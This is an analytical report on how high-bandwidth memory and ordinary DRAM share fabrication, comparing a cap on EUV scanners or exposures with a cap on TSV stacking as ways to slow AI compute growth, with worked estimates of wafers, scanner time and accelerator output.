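# Separating high-bandwidth memory from ordinary DRAM under a cap on EUV lithography

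## How one DRAM factory makes both HBM and ordinary memory

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) sits beside the processor in an AI accelerator. It is a form of DRAM, the working memory of computers and phones, and manufacturers make it in the same factories as ordinary DRAM, from similar silicon wafers. The newest versions of both depend on extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography scanners, which print the finest patterns on a chip and which only the Dutch company ASML sells commercially. If a government capped the number or use of these scanners to slow AI, the cap would also affect the memory in phones, PCs and ordinary servers, because the same scanner can print patterns for either kind of memory.

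Samsung and SK hynix of South Korea and Micron of the United States make nearly all HBM and most other DRAM. Jishnu and Ansari (2026) report in *AI memory boom squeezes legacy DRAM supply, pushing prices higher* that the production lines these companies convert to HBM also make the standard DRAM used in servers and PCs. Whether a limit could restrict HBM without restricting other DRAM depends on where in the factory their production diverges.

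### The DRAM cell and the names of its generations

A DRAM chip stores each bit in a cell made of a capacitor, which either holds electric charge or holds none, and a transistor, which connects the capacitor to the wires that read and write it. The charge leaks away within a fraction of a second, so the chip has to continually read and rewrite every cell, a process called refresh. The cells form a grid. Each wire in one set switches on a whole row of transistors at once, and a crossing set of wires carries the charges to amplifiers at the edge. A 24-gigabit die, a common size for server memory, holds about 26 billion cells.

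The economics of memory depend mostly on how many working cells fit on a wafer, so makers shrink the cell with each generation, or node. Recent node names all begin with a 1, for a feature size between 10 and 19 nanometres: 1x, 1y and 1z, then 1-alpha, 1-beta and 1-gamma, which the Korean makers write as 1a, 1b and 1c. SemiWiki's *Samsung to increase next-generation DRAM 'chip size'... HBM Yield Improvement Priority* puts 1b, the fifth of the series, at an estimated 12 to 13 nanometres. The names are imprecise, and one company's 1b may differ from another's.

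DRAM density once rose about a hundredfold per decade but only doubled in the most recent decade, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Memory Wall*. Because shrinking memory cells now increases density so slowly, a maker that needs many more bits has to run more wafers, which makes its use of wafer area important.

### What EUV does in a DRAM factory

Lithography is the printing step. The factory coats a wafer with a light-sensitive film, projects a pattern onto it from a master plate called a mask (or reticle), develops the film, and etches the pattern into the material below. It repeats this for dozens of layers, with a different mask for each.

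Light with a shorter wavelength can print finer patterns in a single exposure. The usual rule is that the smallest half-pitch (half the distance from one line to the next) equals k × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture. The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the optics gather, and k is a process factor of about 0.28 at best. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) scanners, the older kind, use 193-nanometre light and an aperture of 1.35, which gives a half-pitch of about 40 nanometres. EUV scanners use 13.5-nanometre light and an aperture of 0.33, which gives between 11 and 12 nanometres.

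The densest layers of modern DRAM have patterns finer than 40 nanometres. DUV can print them only through several rounds of printing, deposition and etching per layer. Each round takes time, occupies other tools and adds a chance that the patterns will not line up. Makers adopted EUV because a single exposure can replace this sequence. The scanners are very expensive, so makers reserve them for the layers where they save the most work and print the rest with DUV. The number of EUV layers per wafer ranges from one to roughly half a dozen, depending on the maker and the node.

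The natural unit for a cap is therefore the EUV pass, meaning the exposure of one layer on one whole wafer. A factory with 60,000 passes a month can run 60,000 wafers with one EUV layer each, or 12,000 with five. These numbers are the same whether the wafers become HBM or phone memory. EUV is also no longer a niche within DRAM. Micron expects 1-gamma, its first node with EUV, to become its highest-volume DRAM node ever by wafer output, according to JPMorgan's account in Wccftech's *Micron Warns Memory Crunch Will Outlast 2026*.

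### Where an HBM wafer and a DDR5 wafer part

Samsung has used the same manufacturing process, called 1a, for both HBM and DDR5, the current standard memory of PCs and servers. TechInsights' *Samsung D1a EUV 24Gb DDR5 Memory Floorplan Analysis* (2025) traces a die from a DDR5 server module to this process. I-Connect007, citing the market-research firm TrendForce, reported in 2024 that Samsung also used it for HBM3E, the HBM generation before the current HBM4.

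On a shared line, HBM and ordinary DRAM wafers go through the same sequence of tools, which builds the transistors, the crossing wires and the capacitors. Their patterns differ from the first exposure onward because an HBM die has a different layout and so needs its own mask set. The layout has to leave room for through-silicon vias (TSVs), metal-filled holes that carry power and signals through the die to the dies above and below it.

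The two processes diverge at those holes. *Scaling the Memory Wall* (Patel, Xie and Bennett, 2025) lists what a factory must add to convert DDR capacity to HBM: etchers to cut the vias, deposition and plating tools to fill them, and grinders, temporary bonders and a further etch to thin the wafer from behind until the vias show. HBM wafers also need solder bumps on both faces, except for the top die of a stack, which has bumps on one face and no vias. A DDR5 wafer skips these steps and goes on to testing, sawing and packaging. The thinned HBM dies go into a stack of eight, twelve or more, on top of a base die that handles traffic with the processor. Samsung makes the HBM4 base die on a 4-nanometre logic process instead of a DRAM process, according to Chips and Cheese's *Hot Chips 2026 Samsung and HBM Base*.

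HBM and ordinary DRAM share the cell process, the scanners and the cleanroom, but not the die design, the mask set, the area that TSVs occupy or the stacking steps. Patel and colleagues name TSV tooling as the main bottleneck in conversion, and the industry accordingly measures HBM capacity as TSV capacity, the number of wafers a maker can put through the TSV steps each month.

A maker can redirect wafer starts, the blank wafers that enter the line each month, but nobody can turn a finished DDR5 die into HBM. The die has no vias, and its circuits and wiring leave no space for them. It also has only 4, 8 or 16 data connections, compared with 1,024 for an HBM3E stack.

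Memory makers do move capacity between HBM and ordinary DRAM. In June 2026, TrendForce's *HBM Market Bulletin* (2026) reported that SK hynix had trouble synchronising the interface of its HBM4, that volume production slipped to the third quarter, and that the company moved capacity to DDR5 and to LPDDR5, the equivalent for phones. According to the newspaper Chosun Biz, as relayed by TrendForce's *Memory Giants Split on HBM4 Strategy* (2026), SK hynix chose to slow HBM4 because ordinary DRAM had become more profitable. The motive is disputed, but capacity moved in both accounts. A less solid report, TweakTown's *Samsung shifts focus from HBM to DDR5 modules*, says Samsung is shifting 80,000 wafers a month from HBM to DDR5 server modules.

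How long such a move takes is harder to establish, and the evidence is informal. In *How "fungible" are memory maker fabs for switching between memory types?*, Xebec asked the SemiWiki forum, where people from the industry answer under pseudonyms. One estimated that any change of product takes about five months from wafer start to shipped chip, and longer for HBM. Another, who claims to have run chip factories, said the switch inside the factory means running a new design on the same process, with no downtime beyond changing the reticles. The answers are consistent because the line can switch almost at once, but the wafers already in it must still be finished and the new ones take months to process.

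The five-month figure also depends on spare capacity in the later steps. A maker switching from HBM to DDR5 can leave its TSV tools idle, but one switching from DDR5 to HBM needs TSV and stacking capacity that it may not have. According to the same forum reply, assembly has no flexibility between the two products, and some companies make HBM and DDR in different factories because the two are on different nodes. At any given moment, the sharing can therefore be less complete than the Samsung example suggests.

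### Why AI processors need HBM

Bandwidth, the amount of data that a memory can move each second, is width times rate: the number of data wires multiplied by the bits that each wire carries per second, then divided by 8 to turn bits into bytes. An HBM4 stack has 2,048 data wires. At 10 billion transfers a second on each:

2,048 × 10 billion ÷ 8 = 2,560 billion bytes a second, or about 2.5 terabytes a second.

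Nvidia, the largest seller of AI processors, raised the requirement for its Rubin platform to above 11 billion transfers a second per wire, according to TrendForce's *HBM4 Mass Production Delayed to End of 1Q26* (2026). At that speed, the same formula gives about 2.8 terabytes a second. A DDR5 module with 64 data wires at 6.4 billion transfers a second carries 51 gigabytes a second, the low end of the 50 to 100 gigabytes that Naji gives for such modules in *Total Recall*. The HBM4 stack is about fifty times as fast as the module. Nearly all of that advantage comes from width, because the stack has 32 times as many wires and each wire is less than twice as fast.

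The width of the interface also explains why HBM is stacked. Patel and colleagues point out that a circuit board cannot hold a thousand or more separate wires between two chips, so the memory and the processor have to sit together on an interposer, a finely wired base inside one package. The memory must lie directly against the processor's edge, and only two of the four edges are free because the other two carry the connections out of the package. With so little room beside the processor, capacity has to come from stacking memory chips, which requires TSVs.

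To produce each new token (a word or piece of a word), a language model's processor reads the model's weights from memory, together with a stored record of the conversation so far. Patel and colleagues give 192 gigabytes of HBM at 8 terabytes a second for Nvidia's GB200, which is enough bandwidth to read the whole memory about 42 times a second. Eight DDR5 modules at 100 gigabytes a second each could read the same amount only about four times a second. Operators reduce the bandwidth needed per user by serving many users with each reading of the weights, but Patel and colleagues still find that memory bandwidth limits most of this work, leaving the arithmetic units idle until data arrives. TrendForce's *Micron Warns AI Memory Wall Worsens* (2026) reports that, according to Micron, the gap is widening because the computing speed of accelerators roughly triples every two years while HBM bandwidth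 less than doubles.

### Why HBM takes about three times the wafer area

The wafer ratio is the wafer area HBM needs divided by the area ordinary DRAM needs for the same number of bits. Makers usually put it at about three. HBM needs more area because its dies hold fewer bits per square millimetre, fewer dies on each wafer work, and some stacks fail in assembly.

Density is the best-documented difference between HBM and ordinary DRAM. Patel and colleagues give 0.296 gigabits per square millimetre for SK hynix's DDR4 on the 1z node and 0.16 for its HBM3, which makes the DDR4 1.85 times as dense. They attribute the difference to the area that through-silicon vias (TSVs) take up.

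The next step is assembly, where a stack of twelve DRAM dies on a base die needs twelve good bonds. If each bond succeeds 99% of the time, 0.99^12 = 0.886, or about 89%, of stacks survive. (Patel and colleagues print 87%, a small error.) Dividing 1.85 by 0.886 to account for the failed stacks gives 2.09.

Going from 2.09 to 3 requires the yield of good dies on an HBM wafer to be about 70% of the yield on an ordinary one. If 90% of ordinary dies work, about 63% of HBM dies would. That is a large shortfall, but Patel and colleagues do consider the front end, where the wafer is made, a bigger yield problem for HBM than assembly. They say it is hard to get enough power up the stack through the TSVs, especially during refresh. SK hynix addressed this in HBM3E by increasing the number of TSVs almost sixfold.

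The 70% figure for relative die yield is what remains after accounting for the other factors, so it changes with the assumptions. The 99% yield per bond is illustrative, since makers don't publish the real figure. If it were 98%, only 78% of stacks would survive, and a die yield of about 79% of the ordinary one would explain the rest of the gap. The density figures also come from older products than the HBM3E and DDR5 that makers usually compare. Still, a rougher calculation from other numbers gives a similar result. TrendForce's 2024 estimates, in the I-Connect007 report, put HBM's wafer area at 60% above other DRAM and its yield at 50 to 60%. Dividing 1.6 by those yields gives 2.7 to 3.2, or 2.4 to 2.9 if ordinary DRAM yields 90%.

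A maker can also trade one factor against another. Around the end of 2024, Samsung relaxed the line widths in the outer circuits of its 1c die, which made the die larger and easier to produce. An undated report on SemiWiki credits the change with steadier yields and a more stable TSV process, and puts the yield of 1c dies for HBM4 at 50 to 60%. The larger die worsens the density term and improves the yield term, but the ratio reflects only their product.

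Micron confirmed the overall figure in August 2026 at Hot Chips, an annual chip-design conference, where it said that HBM3E uses about three times as much silicon as the same capacity of DDR5 (ServeTheHome, *Micron Evolving Memory Architectures for AI at Hot Chips 2026*, 2026). An anonymous site adds that Micron does not expect the ratio to improve (0dev, *Micron Reveals HBM Requires Three Times More Wafer Area Than DDR5*). That would be weak evidence alone, but Manish Bhatia, who runs Micron's operations, has said publicly that the ratio is above three and rising (S&P Global, 2026). Sumit Sadana, another Micron executive, expects it to reach nearly four to one by HBM4E, the generation after HBM4 (TrendForce, *Micron Flags HBM4E as Start of Custom HBM Era*, 2026). HBM4 doubles the number of data connections, which probably contributes to the increase.

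At three to one, a maker that moves a tenth of its DDR5 wafers to HBM loses 10% of its DDR5 bits and gains back a third of that as HBM, so its total bit supply falls by almost 7%. A wafer moved back to DDR5 yields three times as many bits as it did as HBM. HBM's share of wafers is also much larger than its share of bits. TrendForce expected HBM to take 35% of advanced DRAM wafer input by the end of 2024. At three to one, those wafers would have held about 15% of advanced DRAM bits.

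### Who makes HBM and who makes DRAM

The same three companies lead in both DRAM and HBM, but in a different order. The DRAM figures below are from TrendForce, as reported in Evertiq's *DRAM industry revenue surges 59.5% in Q2 as supply lags demand* (2026) and *DRAM revenue jumps 24.5% as cloud giants keep ordering* (2026). The HBM figures are from another research firm, Counterpoint, as reported in 박's Korean news article *삼성전자, 2Q HBM 점유율 21%→33% '껑충'* (2026). They add up to 101 because of rounding.

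| Maker | All DRAM, Q2 2026 | All DRAM, Q3 2026 | HBM, Q2 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung | 39.4% | 37.8% | 33% |
| SK hynix | 24.9% | 28.7% | 50% |
| Micron | 23.3% | 20.6% | 18% |

*Shares of worldwide revenue.*

Samsung may already have overtaken SK hynix in HBM. Its share rose from 21% to 33% in a single quarter as its HBM4 began to ship, and the investment bank Bernstein estimates that its third-quarter HBM revenue was $8.7 billion, against $7.6 billion for SK hynix. Bernstein inferred this lead from Korean export statistics, according to 권 (2026), *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석*.

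Bernstein's estimates, divided by TrendForce's totals for the same quarter, would put HBM at about 12% of Samsung's DRAM revenue and 14% of SK hynix's. The SK hynix figure is hard to reconcile with Chosun Biz's June report that HBM made up more than 40% of the company's revenue. Soaring prices for ordinary DRAM explain part of the gap, but hardly all of it.

ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT) of China is the fourth-largest DRAM maker. It had 9% of DRAM revenue in the third quarter by Counterpoint's count, according to The Korea Times' *Samsung retains top spots in global DRAM market in Q3* (2026). CXMT is also building HBM capacity. In August 2025, Patel and colleagues expected its TSV capacity to match Micron's by the end of that year, although its product at the time was HBM2, several generations behind.

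## The case for capping the EUV scanners themselves

A blunt cap limits EUV scanners, or their use, regardless of which chips they print. Its advocates have to accept the harm to ordinary memory or find a way to soften it. But a government would have very few scanners to track, and factories need them to make both the memory in an AI accelerator and the logic chip that does the arithmetic.

### One supplier and a few hundred machines

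In *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, a March 2026 podcast interview, SemiAnalysis founder Dylan Patel estimated that chipmakers had 250 to 300 EUV scanners and that a new one cost $300 million to $400 million. ASML assembles every EUV scanner in the Netherlands, takes it apart, flies it to the customer on many planes and rebuilds it there over many months. Smuggling one would be very hard, and a government could start a register of the world's EUV scanners from ASML's delivery records.

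The number of EUV machines is growing faster than Patel expected in March, when he thought annual output would pass 100 only by the end of the decade. In its second-quarter results, ASML (2026) gave its capacity as around 65 standard EUV machines for 2026. The company plans to increase that by 30% in 2027, to about 85, and is looking into another 30% for 2028, which would make about 110. Adding ASML's figures to Patel's count gives 315 to 365 machines at the end of 2026 and 510 to 560 at the end of 2028, if chipmakers retire none.

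No company other than ASML is close to selling an EUV scanner. Patel thinks China will have working ones by 2030 but won't yet be able to make many, and he thinks it very unlikely that a simpler technology will replace EUV by then. The supply chain also gives more than one government leverage over ASML. Its subsidiary Cymer makes the light source in San Diego, another American plant makes the stage that carries the mask, and the optics come from Carl Zeiss in Europe.

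The Dutch government has used this leverage since 2019 to ban exports of EUV scanners to China, according to *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), a report by Ryan Fedasiuk and Julia Torres for the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank. They judge that the ban has achieved its aim, because China still makes only 1 to 2% as much as the American-led chip industry.

But China's experience also shows how chipmakers can get around a limit on EUV. Its largest contract chipmaker, SMIC, was selling 7-nanometre chips in 2022 despite having no EUV scanners. It printed the finest layers in several DUV exposures. Fedasiuk and Torres cite estimates that SMIC's 5-nanometre process costs 40 to 50% more than the equivalent at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced logic chips, with yields as low as 20%. Buyers who value AI chips highly enough might pay the extra cost.

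Patel thinks the loss in performance from using older logic chips is larger than a comparison of arithmetic speeds suggests. A large model runs on many chips at once. Data moves at tens of terabytes a second or more inside a chip, around one terabyte a second between neighbouring chips, and around a tenth of that between racks. An older process fits less computing power on each chip, so more data has to move over the slower links between chips. Better packaging can recover some of the loss by putting several chips close together, as Huawei has done, but makers of newer chips can use the same packaging. Patel still doesn't rule out a return to 7-nanometre chips if computing power becomes valuable enough.

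### The scanner time behind a gigawatt of AI chips

Patel also calculated how much EUV exposure is needed for one gigawatt of data-centre capacity built with Nvidia's Rubin chips. He gives the number of wafers of each kind, the number of EUV passes on a 3-nanometre wafer, and a total. The other figures in this table follow from his, given an assumption about the 5-nanometre wafers.

| Wafers for one gigawatt | Number | EUV passes per wafer | EUV passes in all |
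|---|---|---|---|
| 3-nanometre logic | 55,000 | 20 | 1.1 million |
| 5-nanometre logic | 6,000 | 10 to 20 (assumed) | 0.06 to 0.12 million |
| DRAM | 170,000 | 4.6 to 4.9 (implied) | about 0.8 million |
| Total | 231,000 | | about 2 million |

The DRAM figure is what remains after subtracting the logic wafers from the total:

2,000,000 − 1,100,000 − 60,000 = 840,000 passes, and 840,000 ÷ 170,000 = 4.9 per wafer.

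With 20 passes on each 5-nanometre wafer instead of 10, the result is 4.6 passes. Patel rounds the total to 2 million, so the result can't be more precise than "four to five". That is toward the upper end of the range for current DRAM, so HBM made with little or no EUV would need fewer passes than he assumes.

Memory therefore accounts for about 40% of the EUV exposure behind a gigawatt of Rubin. The DRAM wafers outnumber the 3-nanometre wafers three to one, but each needs only about a quarter as many passes. Patel does not say whether the 170,000 DRAM wafers are all HBM or include the ordinary DRAM that AI servers also contain. If they include some, HBM's share is below 40%.

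To turn passes into machines, Patel assumes that a scanner exposes 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time:

75 × 0.9 × 8,760 hours = about 591,000 passes a year, and 2,000,000 ÷ 591,000 = 3.4 scanners.

One analyst estimates, in round numbers, that a gigawatt of capacity requires three and a half EUV scanners. Those scanners cost about $1.2 billion, while the gigawatt of capacity costs about $50 billion. The estimate is sensitive to the scanners' speed, and for simplicity he leaves out improvements in it. At 100 wafers an hour, two and a half scanners would be enough.

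AI chips need EUV for logic as well as memory, which is probably the best argument for a blunt cap on scanners over a limit on HBM. A limit on HBM becomes less effective if designers learn to build good AI chips around some other memory, but a limit on EUV would still restrict the processor. Even if the memory needed no EUV, the logic wafers for a gigawatt of AI chips would take about 1.2 million passes, or a year's work for two scanners. A government that doubts it can predict chip design ten years ahead therefore has some reason to prefer capping the scanners.

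### Limiting deliveries or limiting exposures

A blunt cap could limit either how many new scanners ASML ships (a delivery cap) or how many EUV passes chipmakers run on the scanners they already have (an exposure cap).

The delivery cap is much easier to run because it applies to one company that ships fewer than a hundred of these machines a year, under export licences that the Dutch government already issues or refuses. But it works slowly. If deliveries stopped at the end of 2026, 315 to 365 scanners would already be installed. At 3.5 scanners per gigawatt, they could still supply 90 to 104 gigawatts of AI chips a year if they made nothing else. Patel expects the United States to add roughly 20 gigawatts of data-centre capacity in 2026. A freeze would roughly halve the 200 gigawatts a year that he calculates for 700 scanners in 2030, but AI could keep growing for years by using scanner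 time that would otherwise go to chips for phones and PCs.

A cap on scanner deliveries would also leave a gap if it ignored upgrades, because chipmakers can buy improvements that make their installed scanners faster. Demand for these upgrades is strong. According to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026), ASML's revenue from servicing and upgrading installed machines was $3.68 billion in the third quarter, well above the company's guidance, largely because of productivity upgrades. That figure covers all of ASML's machines, including DUV.

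How soon a delivery cap would matter depends on what else is scarce. In March, Patel said that memory makers lacked the cleanroom space for more tools and that new factories would not help much until late 2027 or 2028. He expected scanners to become the main constraint in 2028 or 2029. ASML's third-quarter outlook suggests a somewhat earlier date, since the company now expects demand for its lithography machines to exceed what it can build in both 2027 and 2028. Either way, a cap that began in 2026 would have had little effect in its first year.

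An exposure cap could work immediately. At 591,000 passes a year each, 250 to 300 scanners can run 148 million to 177 million passes. Governments would set a lower total, divide it among factories and adjust it as they learned more. Upgrades would not matter, because a faster scanner would only use up its factory's quota sooner. This flexibility requires supervision inside the factories, where someone has to count the wafers that pass through each scanner and make sure that nobody tampers with the count.

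An exposure cap would at least involve few governments. Tom's Hardware reports that Taiwan and South Korea together accounted for 63% of ASML's equipment revenue in the third quarter of 2026. The cap would achieve little unless both agreed to it.

ASML's servicing could help with enforcement. Fedasiuk and Torres say that immersion DUV scanners, the most advanced DUV type, need specialised maintenance about every six months, and that ASML often does this work on site. They want allied governments to end this servicing for the capable DUV machines already in China. They give no maintenance interval for EUV scanners, but these have more than 100,000 parts and only ASML makes them, so they are unlikely to depend on the company less. ASML's engineers could check the exposure counts during their visits, and the company could withhold service from a factory that had exceeded its quota. This sanction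 would take time to work because the machines would not stop immediately.

Chipmakers would respond to a quota by getting more out of each EUV pass. They could move some layers back to DUV. Memory makers also hope to stack DRAM cells vertically, a design known as 3D DRAM, by the end of the decade or early in the next. Patel expects that change to drastically increase the number of bits per EUV pass. A quota that was strict in 2027 could be loose for memory by 2032, so governments would have to keep lowering it.

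### Who has proposed what

A 2026 opinion piece by Kritika Maheshwari and Otto Barten in the Dutch daily De Volkskrant came closest to proposing a delivery cap. They would let ASML sell its most advanced scanners only to organisations that respect the rule of law and develop AI peacefully, sustainably, safely and under democratic control. This summary of their proposal comes from van Gerven's reply, *You can’t address AI’s risks by banning ASML’s exports* (2026), in the Dutch technology magazine Bits&Chips.

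Their rule sets a condition on buyers but no limit on numbers, so ASML could sell as many scanners as it liked to companies that passed. The rule is still blunt, because a company that failed would lose the machines for all its products, including memory. Van Gerven names Elon Musk's planned chip venture, Terafab, as the main target. Terafab is meant to produce logic chips, memory and advanced packaging, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML CEO says Elon Musk is 'very serious' about TeraFab chipmaking megaproject*, so a refusal would affect both its memory and its processors.

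Van Gerven calls the concerns behind the proposal justified and agrees that AI is advancing faster than governments can establish democratic oversight. He objects to the proposed method, arguing that only international agreements can put meaningful limits on AI. His position is closer to the proposal than it looks, since an exposure cap would itself need an agreement among the countries that host the scanners. A Dutch licensing rule could start sooner, but it would cover only new machines and perhaps ASML's servicing of old ones.

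The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that wants governments to prevent the development of superintelligent AI, has drafted such an agreement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The coalition would prohibit training runs above 10^24 arithmetic operations and monitor runs between 10^22 and 10^24. It would also control exports of AI chips and the inputs for making them. Factories could keep making AI chips, which the coalition would track and monitor.

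The treaty commentary on If Anyone Builds It, the companion site to a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, suggests monitoring HBM production, logic chip fabrication and the later assembly steps, along with key inputs such as EUV scanners. It does not propose capping the number of scanners or their exposures.

MIRI's commentary treats equipment more strictly than chips. Sales of AI chips within member countries would have a presumption of approval, but sales of the equipment for making them would not. AI chips are useful for only a few years, whereas a factory can produce them for many. A country could join the treaty, build up a chip industry with imported machines and then withdraw. This reasoning supports a delivery cap fairly well, though the commentary uses it to justify a milder rule.

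If monitoring fails, their fallback is to ban the production of all new AI chips and have inspectors check that the remaining factories make only non-AI chips. Even this much harsher measure would distinguish between types of chips and leave ordinary memory in production, unlike a blunt cap.

### What advocates say about the harm to ordinary memory

Patel's figures allow a rough estimate of the harm to other chips. If the 20 gigawatts he expects the United States to add in 2026 all used Rubin, they would need 70 scanners for a year, about a quarter of the installed base he estimates. The rest would be printing other chips, so a cut spread evenly over all scanners would remove about three passes from those chips for every pass it took from AI. The estimate is crude because much of this year's capacity uses older chips and it leaves out data centres in other countries. Including those data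 centres would lower the ratio. Chipmakers also would not spread the cut evenly if AI companies outbid everyone else for the remaining wafers.

One reply is that the harm is worth accepting. Scher and colleagues argue this about their agreement as a whole. They concede that it would forgo some benefits of AI and impose costs on industry and financial markets, but they consider those costs smaller than the danger of racing to superintelligence. Someone who shares their view of the danger could say the same about expensive phones and PCs. But the argument works only if the cap slows AI, and it is no reason to choose a blunt cap over a narrower one that slows AI as much.

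Another reply is that governments can cap first and grant exemptions later. Maheshwari and Barten's condition already resembles an exemption for approved buyers. A government could grant extra EUV passes for DDR5 and phone memory. An inspector could check the mask sets, which differ between high-bandwidth memory and ordinary DRAM.

Such an exemption would lose much of the simplicity that makes the scanner an attractive thing to cap. Besides counting passes, inspectors would have to know which masks were in each scanner and follow the wafers far enough to confirm what they became. Adding the exemption to a cap on deliveries would be even harder, because a memory maker that received a scanner for DDR5 could use it for HBM as soon as it changed the masks. The exemption and the inspections would have to last as long as the machine.

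## The case for capping the stacking steps instead

A government could avoid inspecting masks by capping the equipment or throughput of the stacking steps that turn DRAM wafers into HBM, leaving lithography unrestricted. Apart from a few high-capacity server modules that also contain stacked dies, ordinary DRAM skips these steps, so makers could print as many wafers for phones and PCs as their scanners allow. A maker that had reached its HBM limit could use its remaining wafer starts for ordinary DRAM. A stacking cap would therefore tend to increase the supply of ordinary memory, while a blunt cap on EUV would reduce it.

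### From DRAM wafer to finished stack

The first extra step takes place on the DRAM line. An etcher cuts thousands of narrow holes into each die. The holes are far deeper than they are wide but end well short of the back of the wafer. Deposition tools line each hole with an insulator, which keeps current from leaking into the silicon, and then with a thin layer of metal. A plating tool fills the rest with copper. After the line finishes the wiring above the holes, more plating adds small solder bumps to the front of the wafer.

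The copper is still buried under silicon. Patel and colleagues give the standard thickness of a wafer as 775 micrometres, while a die in an HBM stack is only about 30 to 40 micrometres thick, according to The Machine Behind AI's *Memory*, an anonymous online guide, so about 95% of the silicon must be removed. A wafer that thin would bend or break, so a temporary bonder first glues it face down to a stiff carrier. A grinder then removes most of the back, and a second etcher takes off the last few micrometres until the ends of the vias are exposed. This "reveal" etch has to correct for unevenness left by the grinder and stop at the right depth. The back then gets its own bumps, the wafer comes off the carrier, and a saw cuts it into dies.

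A bonder stacks the dies on the base die. The connections are only about 40 micrometres apart, so the bonder must align each die to within a few micrometres, and sometimes to less than one, according to Patel and colleagues. Moulding then encloses the stack in resin. Makers test the dies before stacking, because one bad die can ruin the others, and they test the finished stack.

Patel and colleagues name the bump inspection tool suppliers and most of the bonder makers below, and The Machine Behind AI lists Lam and Disco. The other companies are established suppliers of the machines listed.

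| Step | Main tools | Suppliers include |
|---|---|---|
| Etching the vias | Deep silicon etcher | Lam Research |
| Lining and filling them | Deposition and copper-plating tools | Applied Materials, Lam Research |
| Bumping | Plating and stripping tools, optical inspection | Applied Materials; Camtek and Onto for inspection |
| Bonding to a carrier | Temporary bonder | EV Group, SUSS MicroTec, Tokyo Electron |
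| Thinning and reveal | Grinder, reveal etcher | Disco for grinding |
| Stacking | Die bonder | Hanmi, Hanwha Semitech, ASMPT, Besi |
| Moulding | Moulding press | Towa |
| Testing | Memory tester | Advantest, Teradyne |

The top die needs no vias because it has no die above it to supply with power or signals. It also stays thicker than the others so that the stack survives handling during packaging. A stack of twelve therefore uses eleven DRAM dies with vias, and a limit on TSV wafers would not count the wafers for top dies. A maker could get only about 5% more memory per TSV wafer by building eight-high stacks instead of twelve-high ones, since an eight-high stack gets eight dies of memory from seven dies with vias.

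### Film bonding and mass reflow

Samsung and Micron use thermocompression bonding with a non-conductive film. They place the film between adjacent dies, and the bonder simultaneously heats and presses each die so that the solder melts and the film fills the space around the joints. The bonder repeats this for every layer.

SK hynix uses mass reflow with moulded underfill (MR-MUF). It heats many assembled stacks together to form the joints, then fills the gaps and encloses each stack in one moulding step. Patel and colleagues consider this far more productive. It also removes heat better, partly because the underfill, developed with the materials company Namics, conducts heat better than the film. Its lower force puts less stress on the bumps, which leaves room for extra "dummy" bumps that carry no signal but help with cooling.

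Patel and colleagues write that this method let SK hynix avoid thermocompression bonding, yet the company has bought thermocompression bonders for years. *The TC Bonder Drama* (Wang, 2025) relays a report that machines from the Korean company Hanmi work with both methods. Both accounts can be true if SK hynix uses the bonder to place and tack each die, then forms the final joints in the oven.

If governments limited the number of bonders, Samsung and Micron would probably lose more output than SK hynix, because their method occupies a bonder for longer on each stack. Bonding methods may also change. Makers have long considered hybrid bonding, which joins copper directly to copper without bumps and so leaves room for more dies. In August 2025 Patel and colleagues reported that its expected introduction had slipped from HBM4 to HBM4E. Hybrid-bonded stacks would need different bonders but would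 still need TSVs, so a limit on TSVs would be more durable than a limit on bonding.

### The industry already counts TSV wafers

A cap needs a unit that companies and governments can agree on, and the memory industry already has one for the stacking steps. TrendForce's quarterly *HBM Industry Analysis* (2026) has a section on each supplier's HBM output and "TSV Processing Capacity". The last 2025 edition of TrendForce's *HBM Industry Analysis* (2025) put SK hynix in the lead, with capacity for 150,000 wafers a month.

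More recent figures come from the Korean press, mainly the newspaper ETNews, as cited in TrendForce's *Micron Reportedly to Add 60K HBM Wafers/M* (2026). The 2024 column below contains TrendForce's forecasts from that year, reported in Asia Business Daily's *Lack of Essential TSV Process Experience for 5th Gen HBM Production*.

| Maker | HBM capacity, 2024 forecast | HBM capacity, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
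| Samsung | 130,000 | 150,000 to 200,000 |
| SK hynix | 120,000 to 125,000 | 150,000 to 200,000 |
| Micron | 20,000 | about 100,000 by year-end |
| Total | 270,000 to 275,000 | 400,000 to 500,000 |

*Wafers a month.*

The recent estimates are rough. Another newspaper, Chosun Daily, estimates that Samsung processes around 150,000 wafers a month for HBM, the bottom of ETNews's range, and that half of them are for HBM4. The table also leaves out China's CXMT.

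In a 2025 report on SK hynix's expansion, TrendForce cited an estimate that 900,000 wafers a month would be nearly 40% of world DRAM output. That implies a total of at least 2.25 million, so the three makers' HBM capacity would be about 18 to 22% of all DRAM wafers, or somewhat less if the total has grown since. The share is higher at SK hynix. The same report cites an estimate by the Korean outlet The Bell that HBM took around 30% of the company's DRAM capacity in 2025 and would take nearly 40% by 2027.

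### What a limit in wafers means in accelerators

Suppose governments capped world output of TSV wafers at 300,000 a month. The number of accelerators the resulting HBM could supply depends on the die, the yield and the number of stacks in each accelerator, so the following numbers are assumptions chosen to be roughly right for HBM4.

A 24-gigabit die at 0.20 gigabits per square millimetre measures 120 square millimetres, and about 530 of them fit on a 300-millimetre wafer. If 70% work, the wafer gives 371 good dies. Each twelve-high stack uses eleven of these, plus a top die from a wafer outside the limit, and about 89% of stacks survive assembly:

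371 ÷ 11 × 0.886 = about 30 stacks per TSV wafer.

300,000 wafers × 30 = 9 million stacks a month.

9 million ÷ 8 stacks per accelerator = about 1.1 million accelerators a month.

Eight stacks of 36 gigabytes give an accelerator 288 gigabytes, as in Nvidia's Rubin. If 60% of dies worked instead of 70%, the limit would allow about 0.96 million accelerators a month, and at 80% it would allow 1.28 million. Dylan Patel estimates that each gigawatt of Rubin capacity needs 170,000 DRAM wafers, which gives a result of the same order. At that rate, 3.6 million wafers a year would supply about 21 gigawatts, or more if his figure includes ordinary DRAM.

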